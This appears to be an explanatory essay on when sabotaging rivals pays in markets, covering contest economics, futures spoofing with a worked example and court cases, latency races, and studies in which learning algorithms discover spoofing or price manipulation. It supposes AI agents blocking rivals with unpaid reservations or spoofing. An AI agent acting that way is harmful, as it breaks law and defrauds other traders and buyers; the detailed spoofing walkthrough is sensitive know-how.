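# Which markets reward AI agents for undermining rival agents

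## When hurting a rival pays

Software agents are programs that trade shares, bid for advertising space, book appointments or buy tickets on behalf of a person or a firm. They often compete for the same thing. Suppose two agents are trying to buy the last forty seats at a concert. One might get seats by completing the order form faster than its rival. The other might put all forty seats in its shopping basket without paying and renew the reservation each time it lapses, so that the concert appears sold out to everyone else while its owner looks for people to resell to.

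The first program wins by being better at buying, while the second wins only because nobody else can buy. What the second program does is interference, an act that pays because it makes a rival do worse rather than because it improves one's own offer. A rough test is whether the act would still be worth doing if it had no effect on any rival's performance. Placing a quick order would be, but making forty unpaid reservations would not.

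In electronic markets, interference takes four main forms. A trader can mislead rivals about demand, for instance by placing orders it intends to cancel. It can also block them, as with the seats. An advertiser can drain a rival's budget by repeatedly clicking on the rival's ads. And a program can delay its rivals by flooding the system they all depend on with messages. Such interference is older than software. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economic research by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), describes how John Patterson of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen in the 1890s to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders.

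A lot of conduct harms rivals without interfering with them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that receive several times more job applications than in previous years because applications are now so easy to send. The crowding hurts every applicant, but each one applies to get the job and would do so even if it harmed nobody else.

Agents also differ in who has to work out that interference is profitable. A scripted bot follows rules its owner wrote, so the owner has to think of interfering. A learning algorithm finds its own strategy by trial and error against a reward, such as profit, and may arrive at interference without anyone having thought of it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. If asked to find two seats, it could in principle come up with the idea of holding forty.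 Most of the evidence on interference concerns scripted bots or people using software.

### The payoff test

Interference is worthwhile when it brings in more than it costs:

(p1 − p0)V > c + qF

Interference pays when (p1 − p0)V > c + qF, where V is the value of the prize, p0 the chance of winning it without interference, p1 the chance with interference, c the cost of interfering, q the chance of being caught, and F the penalty if caught. A trader who could raise the chance of winning a $1,000 prize from 10% to 30% by interfering would have an expected gain of $200. If the interference costs $20 and carries a 5% risk of a $2,000 fine, the expected cost is $120 and interference pays. If the risk doubles to 10%, the expected cost rises to $220 and interference no longer pays.

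This is a simplified version of a result from the economics of contests, which are situations where people compete for a prize by spending resources they can't recover. In Chowdhury and Gürtler's general model, each contestant decides how much effort to put into their own performance and how much sabotage to direct at each rival. They add sabotage until the last unit costs as much as it adds to their expected winnings.

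Much of this literature goes back to a 1989 paper by the economist Edward Lazear about pay and promotion inside firms. If a firm rewards workers for doing better than their colleagues, a worker can get ahead by working harder or by making the colleagues do worse, and a bigger gap between the winner's pay and the losers' encourages both. To reduce sabotage, Lazear proposed narrowing the gap. But as he recognized, and as *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) explains, a narrower gap also weakens the incentive to work, so output may rise or fall.

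Most markets don't have a single winner, but hurting rivals can pay there too. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways for a dominant firm to harm smaller ones. If it cuts its prices to drive them out, it loses money now, and faster than they do, in the hope of larger profits later. If it raises their costs instead, they quickly cut their output, so the dominant firm can raise its price or take market share straight away, and it gains even if no rival ever leaves. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

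A dominant firm profits from raising its rivals' costs if doing so raises the price it can charge, at its current output, by more than it raises its own average cost. How far the price rises depends largely on the buyers. If the rivals' marginal cost goes up by one dollar, the price goes up by 1/(1 + e/((1 − s)r)) dollars, where s is the dominant firm's market share, e the elasticity of demand (how readily buyers cut back when the price rises) and r the elasticity of the rivals' supply (how readily they produce more when it does). If the firm has half the market, e = 0.5 and r = 1, the price rises by 50 cents. The firm then profits as long as each dollar it adds to its rivals' costs adds less than 50 cents to its own. If buyers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price doesn't rise and the firm gains nothing.

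### A laboratory test

Saboteurs hide what they do, so it is hard to check outside the laboratory whether people respond to the size of the prize in this way. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, ran an experiment with 336 students, who played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. One player acted as employer and chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's pay and each loser's, which could be 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 points. The other three each chose an effort level, which raised their own output, and a sabotage level, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Effort and sabotage both cost points, and the cost of sabotage rose more steeply. Each competitor's output also included a random number between −60 and +60, and the highest output won.

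Players who cared only about money would have chosen one unit of sabotage for every 12 points of pay gap, which means none under equal pay and 16 units at the widest gap. In the main version of the experiment, average sabotage was 5.7 units under equal pay, where some players sabotaged colleagues despite having nothing to win by it, and 11.0 when there was a prize. Across all versions, sabotage rose by 0.041 units for each point of pay gap, about half the predicted 0.083, and more than half of the total increase came with the smallest prize. A larger V therefore increased sabotage, as the payoff test implies, but by less than predicted.

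Average sabotage fell in two variations that kept the payoffs the same. In the main version, the instructions used neutral language, players picked numbers A and B, and sabotage averaged 9.5. It fell to 7.1 when the instructions spoke of employers, employees and "sabotage" instead. When all four players could message each other, it fell to 4.4, and groups often settled on high, equal pay. The effect of messaging was gone by the final round, when the players had no further dealings to protect. Unlike a scripted bot, an AI agent works from text, so the word "sabotage" might affect its behavior, though an experiment on students can't settle that.

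### One rival or all of them

The gain from undermining rivals depends at least as much on the number of competitors as on the prize. If n equal contestants, including the interferer, compete for one prize of V = $1,000, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning. Removing one rival raises the interferer's chance to 1/(n − 1), a gain worth V/(n(n − 1)). Blocking all the rivals makes winning certain, a gain worth V(1 − 1/n).

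| Contestants | Removing one rival is worth | Blocking all rivals is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | $500 |
| 3 | $167 | $667 |
| 5 | $50 | $800 |
| 10 | $11 | $900 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $990 |

Sabotaging a single rival pays less as the number of contestants grows, because the saboteur bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its remaining rivals. If one of ten contestants drops out and its chance of winning was worth $100, the other nine split that value evenly, so the saboteur gains about $11. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) makes this argument about lobbying and concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. A lobby group that discredits one competitor also helps all the others, whereas it alone benefits from improving its own case. A saboteur that can block all its rivals at once doesn't have to share the benefit.

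Each removal is worth more than the one before. With ten contestants, removing the first rival is worth $11, and removing the ninth, which leaves the interferer alone, is worth $500. If each removal costs $50, removing one rival or even five loses money, removing eight breaks even, and removing all nine costs $450 and brings in $900. In a crowded market, interference therefore pays best when a single cheap act affects every rival, as holding every seat does. Disabling the other buyers' computers one by one would be a much worse investment.

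Rivals are seldom equal, though the example treats them that way. In most of the research that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, saboteurs target the strongest opponent. Suppose one of ten contestants has a 55% chance of winning and the other nine have 5% each. If the favourite drops out and the rest keep their relative odds, each of the nine goes from 5% to about 11%. Their expected winnings rise by $61 each, compared with $11 among equals. A market with many participants can therefore still reward an attack on a dominant one.

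The payoff also depends on whether interference shuts rivals out or only weakens them. If equal contestants compete for $1,000 and their chances of winning are proportional to performance, making every rival 10% worse is worth $26 with two contestants and only $10 with ten. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, models a contest of this kind, in which each contestant can sabotage all the others at once. For a prize of 200, predicted sabotage per contestant falls from 49 units with two contestants to about 8 with five, while productive effort falls only from 50 to 32. But in a race where the fastest order takes everything, slowing all the others by a millisecond may be as good as blocking them.

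There is little evidence on how the number of rivals affects sabotage, and some of it doesn't fit the theory. In a 2008 experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch found that tournament size made no difference to sabotage. But each act of sabotage hit all the opponents, so, as Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, the sharing problem didn't arise. Stäbler tested the model on groups of up to five people, with a prize worth 18 euros. Sabotage fell as groups grew, but in groups of three, four and five it stayed above the predicted level. Stäbler suggests that people may enjoy winning more when they beat more opponents, or may simply be spiteful, and warns against relying on larger groups to curb sabotage. The model may be right about the monetary incentives but still underestimate how much people sabotage. A scripted bot feels neither enjoyment nor spite, so the warning applies to it only if its owner does.

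### Four questions to ask of a market

Harming a rival helps an agent only if what the rival loses becomes available to somebody else. A concert hall has a fixed number of seats, so if one buyer fails to get a seat, another can have it, but keeping someone from downloading a song doesn't help the next customer. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that every model of sabotage assumes a fixed total chance of winning, and that this need not hold in patent races or advertising. In a closely related result, Salop and Scheffman find that raising rivals' costs pays best when customers keep buying at the higher price. Sellers in that position may earn more by all keeping prices high than by fighting.

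Hurting a rival is more likely to pay when the interferer can reach its rivals easily, which affects both c and how far one act moves the odds. Lazear suggested keeping competing workers in separate places. Citing Lazear's work, Amegashie reports that before its break-up, the telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from a subsidiary rather than from head office, where there appeared to be more sabotage. Hiding who is ahead can also help, because a saboteur then doesn't know whom to target. Neither measure does much against an act that hits every rival through a shared system.

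The interferer may not keep the whole gain. Part of it may leak to other rivals, as Konrad argues, and an organiser may take the prize back. If detection means forfeiting the prize on top of the fine, the test becomes (1 − q)p1V − p0V > c + qF, which is harder to pass. Curry and Mongrain, in a 2009 paper on cheating that Chowdhury and Gürtler apply to sabotage, found that giving forfeited prizes to the other contestants helps deter cheating. Contestants then have another reason to stay honest, because they may move up when others lose their prizes.

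Finally, the profit from interference depends on how likely the interferer is to be caught and how large the penalty is. The penalty needed to deter interference rises steeply as detection gets rarer. Suppose blocking nine rivals is worth $900 and costs $10. If half of all interferers are caught, a fine above $1,780 is enough to deter them. If only one in a hundred is caught, the fine has to exceed $89,000. Sport provides some field evidence that penalties matter. In 2009 a change in the rules of judo let each fighter commit one defensive offence without penalty, and Balafoutas and colleagues found that such offences then became more common at the world championships. The threat of retaliation also deters sabotage in laboratory experiments, but the victim has to know who did it and the two have to meet again. Neither is likely if a bot's owner can open a new account whenever an old one attracts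 attention. Retaliation can also lead to escalating attacks from both sides.

### Where AI agents come in

By September 2025, AI agents could search shopping sites for products. Shahidi and colleagues expected them to catch on first where people already employ human agents or rely on large matching platforms, as in job search, property, freelance work and short-term rentals. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and they expect AI agents to extend this practice.

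*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a situation much like the concert. Two personal assistants, acting for different users, try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The paper proposes that they bid for it, and that the one that gives way receives virtual currency to spend on requests its user cares about more. In terms of the payoff test, this is Lazear's remedy, because paying the loser narrows the gap between winning and losing and so reduces the reward for keeping the other assistant out. Without such a scheme, on a site that serves whoever asks first, the room is a fixed prize, and an assistant may be able to secure it with an unpaid reservation.

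AI agents may also be unusually evenly matched if many users rely on the same few models, which could encourage sabotage. Brown and Chowdhury studied British horse races and found more interference between jockeys in handicap races, where the better horses carry extra weight to even out the field. Horse racing is very different from competition between booking assistants, but a similar effect is plausible because a small act of interference is most likely to change the result when the contest is close.

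AI agents differ most from people on the penalty side of the test. The owner pays any fine, which can be enough to deter the owner of a scripted bot, who wrote the rules and can weigh the risk in advance. A learning algorithm responds to a penalty only if the penalty is part of its reward. An AI agent's response depends on what its training and instructions have led it to pursue, and Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what that is. They compare specifying a reward to writing a contract, which never covers every case. They also point out that few tests measure how AI agents perform alongside other agents. A heavy fine might therefore worry the owner without changing the agent's conduct, and an agent might also decline to interfere in a market where interference would be profitable.

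## Fake orders in futures markets

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as copper or a basket of shares, at a set price on a later date. Most futures trade on electronic exchanges, where traders can see how much others are offering to buy and sell at each price in a public list called the order book. A trader can make demand look stronger than it is by posting orders to buy and cancelling them before anyone accepts, which regulators call spoofing. Spoofing is probably the best-documented way of misleading rival programs, because exchanges record every order and several spoofers have been taken to court.

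### One spoof, step by step

A limit order sets a price and stays in the order book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at once at the best price in the book. The best bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any waiting seller asks. When several orders have the same price, the earliest trades first.

Suppose a trader wants to sell ten contracts when the best bid is $100.00 and the best ask is $100.02. A market order would sell them immediately at $100.00. To get $100.01, the trader would have to wait for a buyer, who may never come.

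| Price | Before | During the spoof |
|---|---|---|
| $100.04 | 40 for sale | 40 for sale |
| $100.03 | 30 for sale | 30 for sale |
| $100.02 | 25 for sale | 25 for sale |
| $100.01 | none | 10 for sale (genuine) |
| $100.00 | 20 wanted | 20 wanted |
| $99.99 | 30 wanted | 180 wanted (150 fake) |
| $99.98 | 40 wanted | 190 wanted (150 fake) |

The trader first offers the ten contracts at $100.01, which is now the lowest asking price, and then posts orders to buy a total of 300 contracts at $99.99 and $99.98. These orders are unlikely to be filled, because sellers will fill the orders for 20 contracts at $100.00 first. The book now shows 390 contracts wanted, of which only 90 are really wanted, and 105 for sale. A program that compares the two totals predicts that the price will rise, and it buys the ten contracts at $100.01 while they are still available. The trader then cancels the fake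 orders, and the book goes back to how it was.

The spoofer has gained one cent per unit, or $100 on the ten contracts if each covers 1,000 barrels of oil. The spoofer can then place fake sell orders to push the price down and buy the contracts back for less. A program can finish this cycle in under a second and repeat it thousands of times.

Spreading the fake orders over several prices, as here, is called layering. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, explain that spoofers rarely post fake orders at the best price, because somebody might accept them. Spoofers instead post them far enough from the best price to reduce that risk but close enough to still move the price. Fabre and Challet also ran a detection model on bitcoin and ether orders at the Coinbase exchange and found that 31% of large orders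 could have spoofed the market. This doesn't show that those orders were fake, since an honest large order moves the price too.

In the payoff test, spoofing has a very low c because posting and cancelling orders costs almost nothing. It also works against many rivals at once, since one set of fake orders reaches every program that uses the book. Other sellers can take some of the gain, though. If any had already been waiting at $100.01, the misled program would have bought from them first. The spoofer avoided this by offering a price that nobody else was offering, which put its order at the front of the queue.

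### Why programs that use the book are the natural victims

Spoofing works because the order book normally contains useful information. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a 2023 paper, measured this with a month of data from the Nasdaq stock exchange. They defined the tilt of the book as

ω = (Vb − Va)/(Vb + Va)

where Vb is the volume waiting at the best bid and Va the volume waiting at the best ask. They called the book buy-heavy when ω was above 1/3, which means at least twice as much volume on the buying side, and sell-heavy when it was below −1/3.

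Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy, but they were smaller on average, so buying volume was only nearly four times as high. A seller's limit order was therefore more likely to trade. For Apple, a sell order at the best price had a 12.9% chance of trading within one second with a neutral book and a 19.1% chance with a buy-heavy one. For Cisco, the chances were 1.5% and 3.8%. These pairs are roughly the p0 and p1 of the payoff test, if a fake order has the same effect as the mostly genuine ones in the data.

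A program that ignored the tilt of the order book would give up a good predictor. In a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, cited by Cartea and colleagues, trading firms reported that their algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and the tilt is one of the main ones.

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) studied fake orders using simulated traders. Some traders set their prices from their own estimate of the security's value plus a random markup, and ignored the orders waiting in the book. Others used recent orders to estimate how likely an offer at each price was to succeed, then chose the price with the highest expected gain. The traders could choose among eleven strategies of these two types, and the researchers looked for mixes in which no trader would do better by switching. In most of the market conditions they tested, at least some traders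 in these mixes chose strategies that used the order book.

The researchers then added a spoofer that kept a fake order for 200 units just below the best bid. Genuine orders on each side of the book averaged only 12 units in the market with 28 traders and 30 in the market with 65. Prices rose wherever some traders used the book. Traders that ignored the book didn't change their offers, because they were programmed not to look at it.

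Ignoring the book reliably protects traders from spoofing, but not all of them do it. When Wang and colleagues let the traders choose again with the spoofer present, fewer used the book, though some still did in most conditions. Even with spoofing, markets with book users generally produced larger total gains from trade than markets without them.

### Coscia, Sarao and JPMorgan

The US Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010. The first person convicted under the ban was Michael Coscia, who ran a small high-frequency trading firm in New Jersey. In 2011 he had a programmer write two programs that placed a small order on one side of the book and large ones on the other, much as in the example above. He made about $1.4 million with them in roughly ten weeks. About 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. In 2013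 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, made him give up the $1.4 million and pay a fine of the same size. A jury convicted him of fraud and spoofing in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in London. His software kept large sell orders a few steps above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what became known as the "flash crash". Wang and colleagues recount that before the crash he allegedly placed orders worth about $200 million, then changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Later research has cast doubt on whether he caused the crash. US prosecutors charged him with 22 criminal counts in 2015, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of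 fraud and one of spoofing. He agreed to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a $25.7 million fine. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement, after he had spent four months in jail and helped the prosecutors.

In the largest case, traders at JPMorgan entered hundreds of thousands of fake orders for precious metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016, largely by hand rather than with bots. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920 million: a $436 million fine, $312 million in compensation and $172 million in forfeited profits. Two of its former metals traders were later sentenced to one and two years in prison.

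These cases show how often spoofers would have to be caught for fines alone to deter them. Suppose a spoofer who is caught gives up a profit G and pays a fine F, and the fake orders cost nothing. Spoofing is then profitable on average whenever the chance of being caught is below G/(G + F).

| Case | Who placed the orders | Profit surrendered | CFTC fine | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
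| Coscia | Scripted bot | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | 50% |
| Sarao | A person using scripted software | $12.9 million | $25.7 million | 33% |
| JPMorgan | People | $172 million | $436 million | 28% |

Including the compensation lowers JPMorgan's figure to 19%. Nobody knows the true chance of being caught, but the bank's traders placed fake orders for eight years. If that chance is much below these levels, most of the deterrence has to come from the fear of prison, which a program doesn't have.

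Prosecutions have continued. In June 2026, a hedge fund founder was facing five years in prison over an extensive spoofing scheme (Appel, 2026, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*). At the CME, notices for disruptive practices fell sharply in 2025 and total penalties were lower (Traders Magazine, 2026, *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025*). The drop in notices is hard to interpret because the category also covers other offences, such as flooding the exchange's systems with messages, and because fewer notices could reflect less spoofing or less success in catching it.

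### Who loses

Some people defend spoofing on the grounds that fake orders fool and hurt only predatory high-frequency traders. These traders watch the order book for signs that, say, a pension fund has started buying, then buy first and sell to the fund at a higher price. The argument has some support, since staff of Citadel, one of the biggest high-frequency trading firms, testified for the prosecution at Coscia's trial.

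In the JPMorgan case, the bank's compensation bill, which was meant to reflect other traders' losses, was 1.8 times its own profit. But the total doesn't show whether fast trading firms or ordinary investors bore most of those losses.

The simulations by Wang and colleagues show more clearly which traders lose from spoofing. With 28 traders in the market, those who used the order book lost a combined 184 units of surplus (gains from trade) to spoofing, while those who ignored it gained 19. With 65 traders, the first group lost 238 and the second gained 40. The net loss was less than 1% of the largest possible gains from trade in both markets.

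In the model, these traders lost from spoofing even though they were neither fast nor predatory. Each came to the market about once every 200 time steps, traded one unit at a time and had its own reasons for wanting to own the security. They used the order book to judge a fair price, and by doing so they generally made prices more accurate.

The spoofer itself gained very little. In the smaller market, a trader that bought at a low price, waited and sold at a higher one earned 201.8 units on average, and adding fake orders raised this to 206.1. The spoofer held only one unit of the asset at a time in this test, so the figures are a poor guide to profits in real markets. They show that a spoofer can profit from fake orders even when other traders lose far more than it gains.

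Evidence from real exchanges also suggests that spoofing harms more than just fast traders. They are probably among the main victims, but the defence is probably wrong that they are the only ones. Cartea and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Taiwan's futures exchange by Yun-Yi Wang, which found that spoofing made prices more volatile and widened the gap between the best bid and the best ask. Everyone who needs to trade immediately pays that gap, including ordinary investors. They also cite a 2013 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that spoofers on the Korean stock exchange made substantial extra profits and tended to choose volatile shares in smaller, less transparent companies. This suggests that the spoofers weren't targeting fast traders, who would be easier to find in heavily traded shares.

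### Do learning algorithms find spoofing on their own?

Coscia had to explain spoofing to a programmer, but a learning algorithm might discover it without being told. Early experiments tested only part of this idea. In 2016 Martínez-Miranda and colleagues let an algorithm choose between honest and manipulative actions, including spoofing, and studied when it would choose the manipulative ones. In 2020 Mizuta showed that an algorithm in an artificial market could discover a different trick, buying to push the price up and then selling to traders who follow trends.

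Cartea and colleagues model a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices. At each step, its algorithm can post a small or large limit order on either side, buy or sell one unit with a market order, or do nothing. Limit orders that haven't traded disappear before the next step. No single action is a spoof, so the algorithm can spoof only by posting a large order on one side and following it with an order on the other.

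The algorithm's reward at each step is

Y − αq²

where Y is the change in its wealth, q the number of units it holds (negative if it has sold units it doesn't own) and α its aversion to holding them. A market maker with a high α wants to get back to zero quickly. One with a low α doesn't mind carrying a few units for a while.

The main result is a test that depends only on how likely orders are to trade. Sell orders must be most likely to trade when the book is buy-heavy and least likely when it is sell-heavy, with the opposite pattern for buy orders. A sell order must also be more likely to trade than a buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. If these conditions hold and a large order can shift the book's balance, the most profitable strategy includes spoofing for some values of α. The Nasdaq data met the test's conditions for all six shares examined,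 at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second.

Suppose the algorithm holds two Cisco shares, the book is sell-heavy, and it has two five-second steps in which to sell one. By a rough calculation, offering a share in both steps gives it a 13.0% chance of selling if the book stays as it is. If it instead uses the first step to place a large buy order that makes the book buy-heavy, its chance of selling in the second is 17.7%, but there is also an 18.5% chance that the buy order trades and leaves it with three shares. Because of this risk, only a market maker that tolerates some inventory will spoof. Cartea and colleagues prove that when α is high enough, the algorithm won't learn to spoof while it has a position to unwind. The same happens as the gap between the best bid and the best ask shrinks towards zero.

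For Amazon, by contrast, offering a share in both steps gives a higher chance of a sale (65.8%) than offering one after a large buy order (56.7%). Spoofing can still be the best strategy for Amazon in the model, because the algorithm benefits if the large buy order trades. It then owns another share, bought at the lower price, and the tilt created by its order helps it sell at the higher price. Earlier research on spoofing had assumed that spoofers want their large orders not to trade.

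The paper proves that spoofing is the best strategy under certain conditions, so the claim that an algorithm "will learn" to spoof holds only if the algorithm finds the best strategy. The basic model also assumes that a large order always tilts the order book. Without this assumption, the result still held for most of the stocks if the order tilted the book between 50% and 80% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it had to do so between 80% and 96% of the time. Real trading firms might react more cautiously to a sudden large order than the average response in the data suggests, especially if they have met spoofers before.

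Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers whose algorithms kept learning while they traded. The two rarely posted large orders on opposite sides, which would have spoiled each other's spoofs. This accounted for less than 5% of large orders in the Amazon and Cisco simulations. With Amazon at half-second intervals and no shares to start with, the two algorithms together spoofed about 53 times in 50 steps, compared with 42 when each traded alone, because each could take advantage of the tilt the other had created. When both started with four shares to sell, the total was 47 when each traded alone and 16 when they traded together. However, each algorithm had started with the best strategy for trading alone instead of learning from scratch.

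*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) came closer to testing whether an algorithm would discover manipulation unprompted, though with real trades instead of fake orders. Its simulated market has no order book. Each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it, but a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 26% further. A trader can therefore raise the price with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that lower it by less. The algorithm had 21 steps, had to finish with no holdings and received only the time, the price and its own position as inputs. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last.

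The researchers compared it with an optimiser that knew the equations of the market but had to estimate their parameters from data.

| Volatility of the price | Learning algorithm, 500 rounds | Optimiser, 500 samples | Optimiser, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0168 | 11 (could be chance) | −5,942 | −4,082 |

The figures are average profits in ten-thousandths of a unit of cash. With the same amount of data, the learning algorithm did much better than the optimiser, which lost heavily because its estimates were so poor. At medium volatility, the learning algorithm also beat an optimiser with ten times as much data.

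There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Tsaknaki and colleagues based their highest volatility level on real trading in Microsoft shares, and there the algorithm's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It made a reliable profit only when prices were five to nine times less volatile. The reward also encouraged the algorithm to buy first, because it credited every purchase immediately. When the researchers reversed the sign of that credit, the algorithm sold first. It also had to end with no holdings, so its pattern of buying steadily and then selling everything was partly a product of the setup.

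The case that learning algorithms could discover spoofing is stronger in theory than in experiments, and none of these results comes from live trading. An AI agent's training text probably includes descriptions of spoofing, so the agent wouldn't need thousands of trials to find the idea, but the text probably also includes the fact that spoofing is illegal. These experiments can't show which would affect the agent's behavior more.

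### A law about intent

The 2010 ban, part of the Dodd–Frank Act, defines spoofing as making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before it trades. The law needs something like intent because cancelling orders is normal. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, half of them within a second. Coscia's programmer could testify that Coscia had asked for large orders to act as a decoy. Without that kind of evidence, a spoofer is hard to distinguish from a market maker that often cancels its orders.

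This definition fits a learning algorithm badly. The owner in Cartea and colleagues' model tells the algorithm to make a profit without holding too much inventory and gives it a list of ordinary actions, so nobody has planned a deception. It also isn't clear that the algorithm intends to cancel anything, because in the Amazon case it does better when the large order trades. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024), a later presentation of the work, treats that case as a separate kind of manipulation and notes that the Act's narrow focus misses it. The paper also includes orders that expire automatically, which nobody has to cancel.

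If a court must find intent and there is none, the q in the payoff test is zero, however closely the exchange watches. Owners would also have a reason not to look too carefully at what their algorithms had learned. Intent may be easier to prove with an AI agent, because it often writes out its reasoning before acting. Prosecutors could use this reasoning as they now use traders' messages, if it accurately reflects why the agent acted.

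Regulators could instead judge orders by their effects. The European Union's market abuse rules already do this to some extent, since they cover orders that give false or misleading signals about supply and demand. Cartea and colleagues likewise follow a definition by the legal scholars Fox and Guan and the economist Glosten, in which the wrong is posting large orders that mislead other traders. But an effects test could catch innocent people. If almost a third of large orders on a crypto exchange could spoof the market, regulators need more evidence than a large order and a price movement. A repeated pattern of large orders on one side of the market followed by trades on the other would be better evidence, though a spoofer can hide it by using two exchanges.

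Regulators can also act before trading starts. EU rules require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour, and in the United States people who develop trading algorithms for shares must register as securities traders. Regulators could use the conditions in Cartea and colleagues' model to identify which markets are most at risk.

Other proposals would make spoofing less profitable without requiring anyone to prove intent. Some researchers have suggested charging a fee for each cancelled order, which would raise c. Critics reply that honest market makers also cancel constantly, and that a fee might drive them away when markets most need them. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the best one or more price levels on each side of the book. A spoofer then has to place its fake orders further away, and it has more trouble seeing when those orders are about to trade. In their simulations,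 this greatly reduced both the distortion of prices and the spoofer's profit. The book generally remained useful to other traders with one or two levels hidden, but with four hidden, many of them stopped using it in some markets.

Owners could also change their algorithms' objectives. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest building a ban on manipulation into the training. In Cartea and colleagues' model, raising α far enough would stop the manipulation, but it would also cost the owner profit, because a market maker that is too averse to holding inventory passes up honest trades.

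## Speed races and message floods on stock exchanges

A spoofer profits because its rivals misread the order book, but a program can also profit when rivals read it correctly a few millionths of a second too late. Stock exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival, which makes much of ordinary trading a race.

### Why the first message takes everything

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when a closely related futures contract jumps in price, so that the shares are now worth £10.01. Until the market maker cancels its offer, whoever buys the shares makes £10. Every fast trading firm sees the jump at practically the same moment, so the market maker sends a cancellation while the other firms send orders to buy. The exchange acts on whichever message reaches it first and all the others fail, so a firm that comes second by a millionth of a second earns no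 more than one that comes last.

Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that the profit doesn't depend on anyone having better information or even better equipment. If five equally fast firms react to the news and one of them is the market maker, it has only a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time. It loses £8 on average whenever the price jumps like this, and makes up the loss by charging investors a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. The firms also spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and computers next door to the exchange, although an improvement that every firm copies doesn't change their chances.

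### Counting races in London

Ordinary market data can't show a race because it leaves out the losers. An order that arrives too late to trade, or a cancellation that arrives too late to cancel, never changes the order book, but the exchange does send the firm a reply saying it was too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used these replies to find races. They obtained every message that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in 2015, and looked for moments when several firms tried to trade on or cancel the same outdated quote and only some succeeded. They then valued each race by comparing its price with the market price shortly afterwards.

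The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). With margins this small, random variation inside the exchange's computers sometimes determines the winner. In about 4% of races, the exchange processed the winning message first even though a losing one had arrived slightly earlier. Races made up 22% of trading volume, and 44% on the broadest definition, which allowed up to three milliseconds between messages.

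The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner's trade was losing money one second later. The total is still large, with race profits equal to about 0.005% of the value of all other trading, while investors paid just over 0.03% on average to trade. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that trading would cost 17% less without races, and that races in shares are worth around $5 billion a year worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data in one country, so it is much less certain than the race counts.

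Recent work has looked for races elsewhere. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) finds an average of 68 latency-arbitrage opportunities per share per day in 120 US shares between 2010 and 2023, and a maximum of 1,211. These are price gaps that a fast trader could have exploited, not attempts to exploit them, so the count doesn't show that races are rarer in the United States. Orders also arrive within microseconds of each other at the CME, the futures exchange where Coscia traded. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats races as the leading explanation but can't confirm it, because the CME's public data omit failed attempts.

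### Being faster and making others slower

Most firms try to win races by being faster, and some bend the rules to do it. *Inside the TCP Packet Splitting Exploit*, an independent newsletter article (Bawa, 2026), describes traders who split an order into pieces and sent part of it to the CME before the news arrived, leaving less to send afterwards. The exchange introduced a three-microsecond penalty for this, and firms have paid at least $145,000 in fines. The traders gained an unfair advantage by speeding up their own orders, not by interfering with their rivals.

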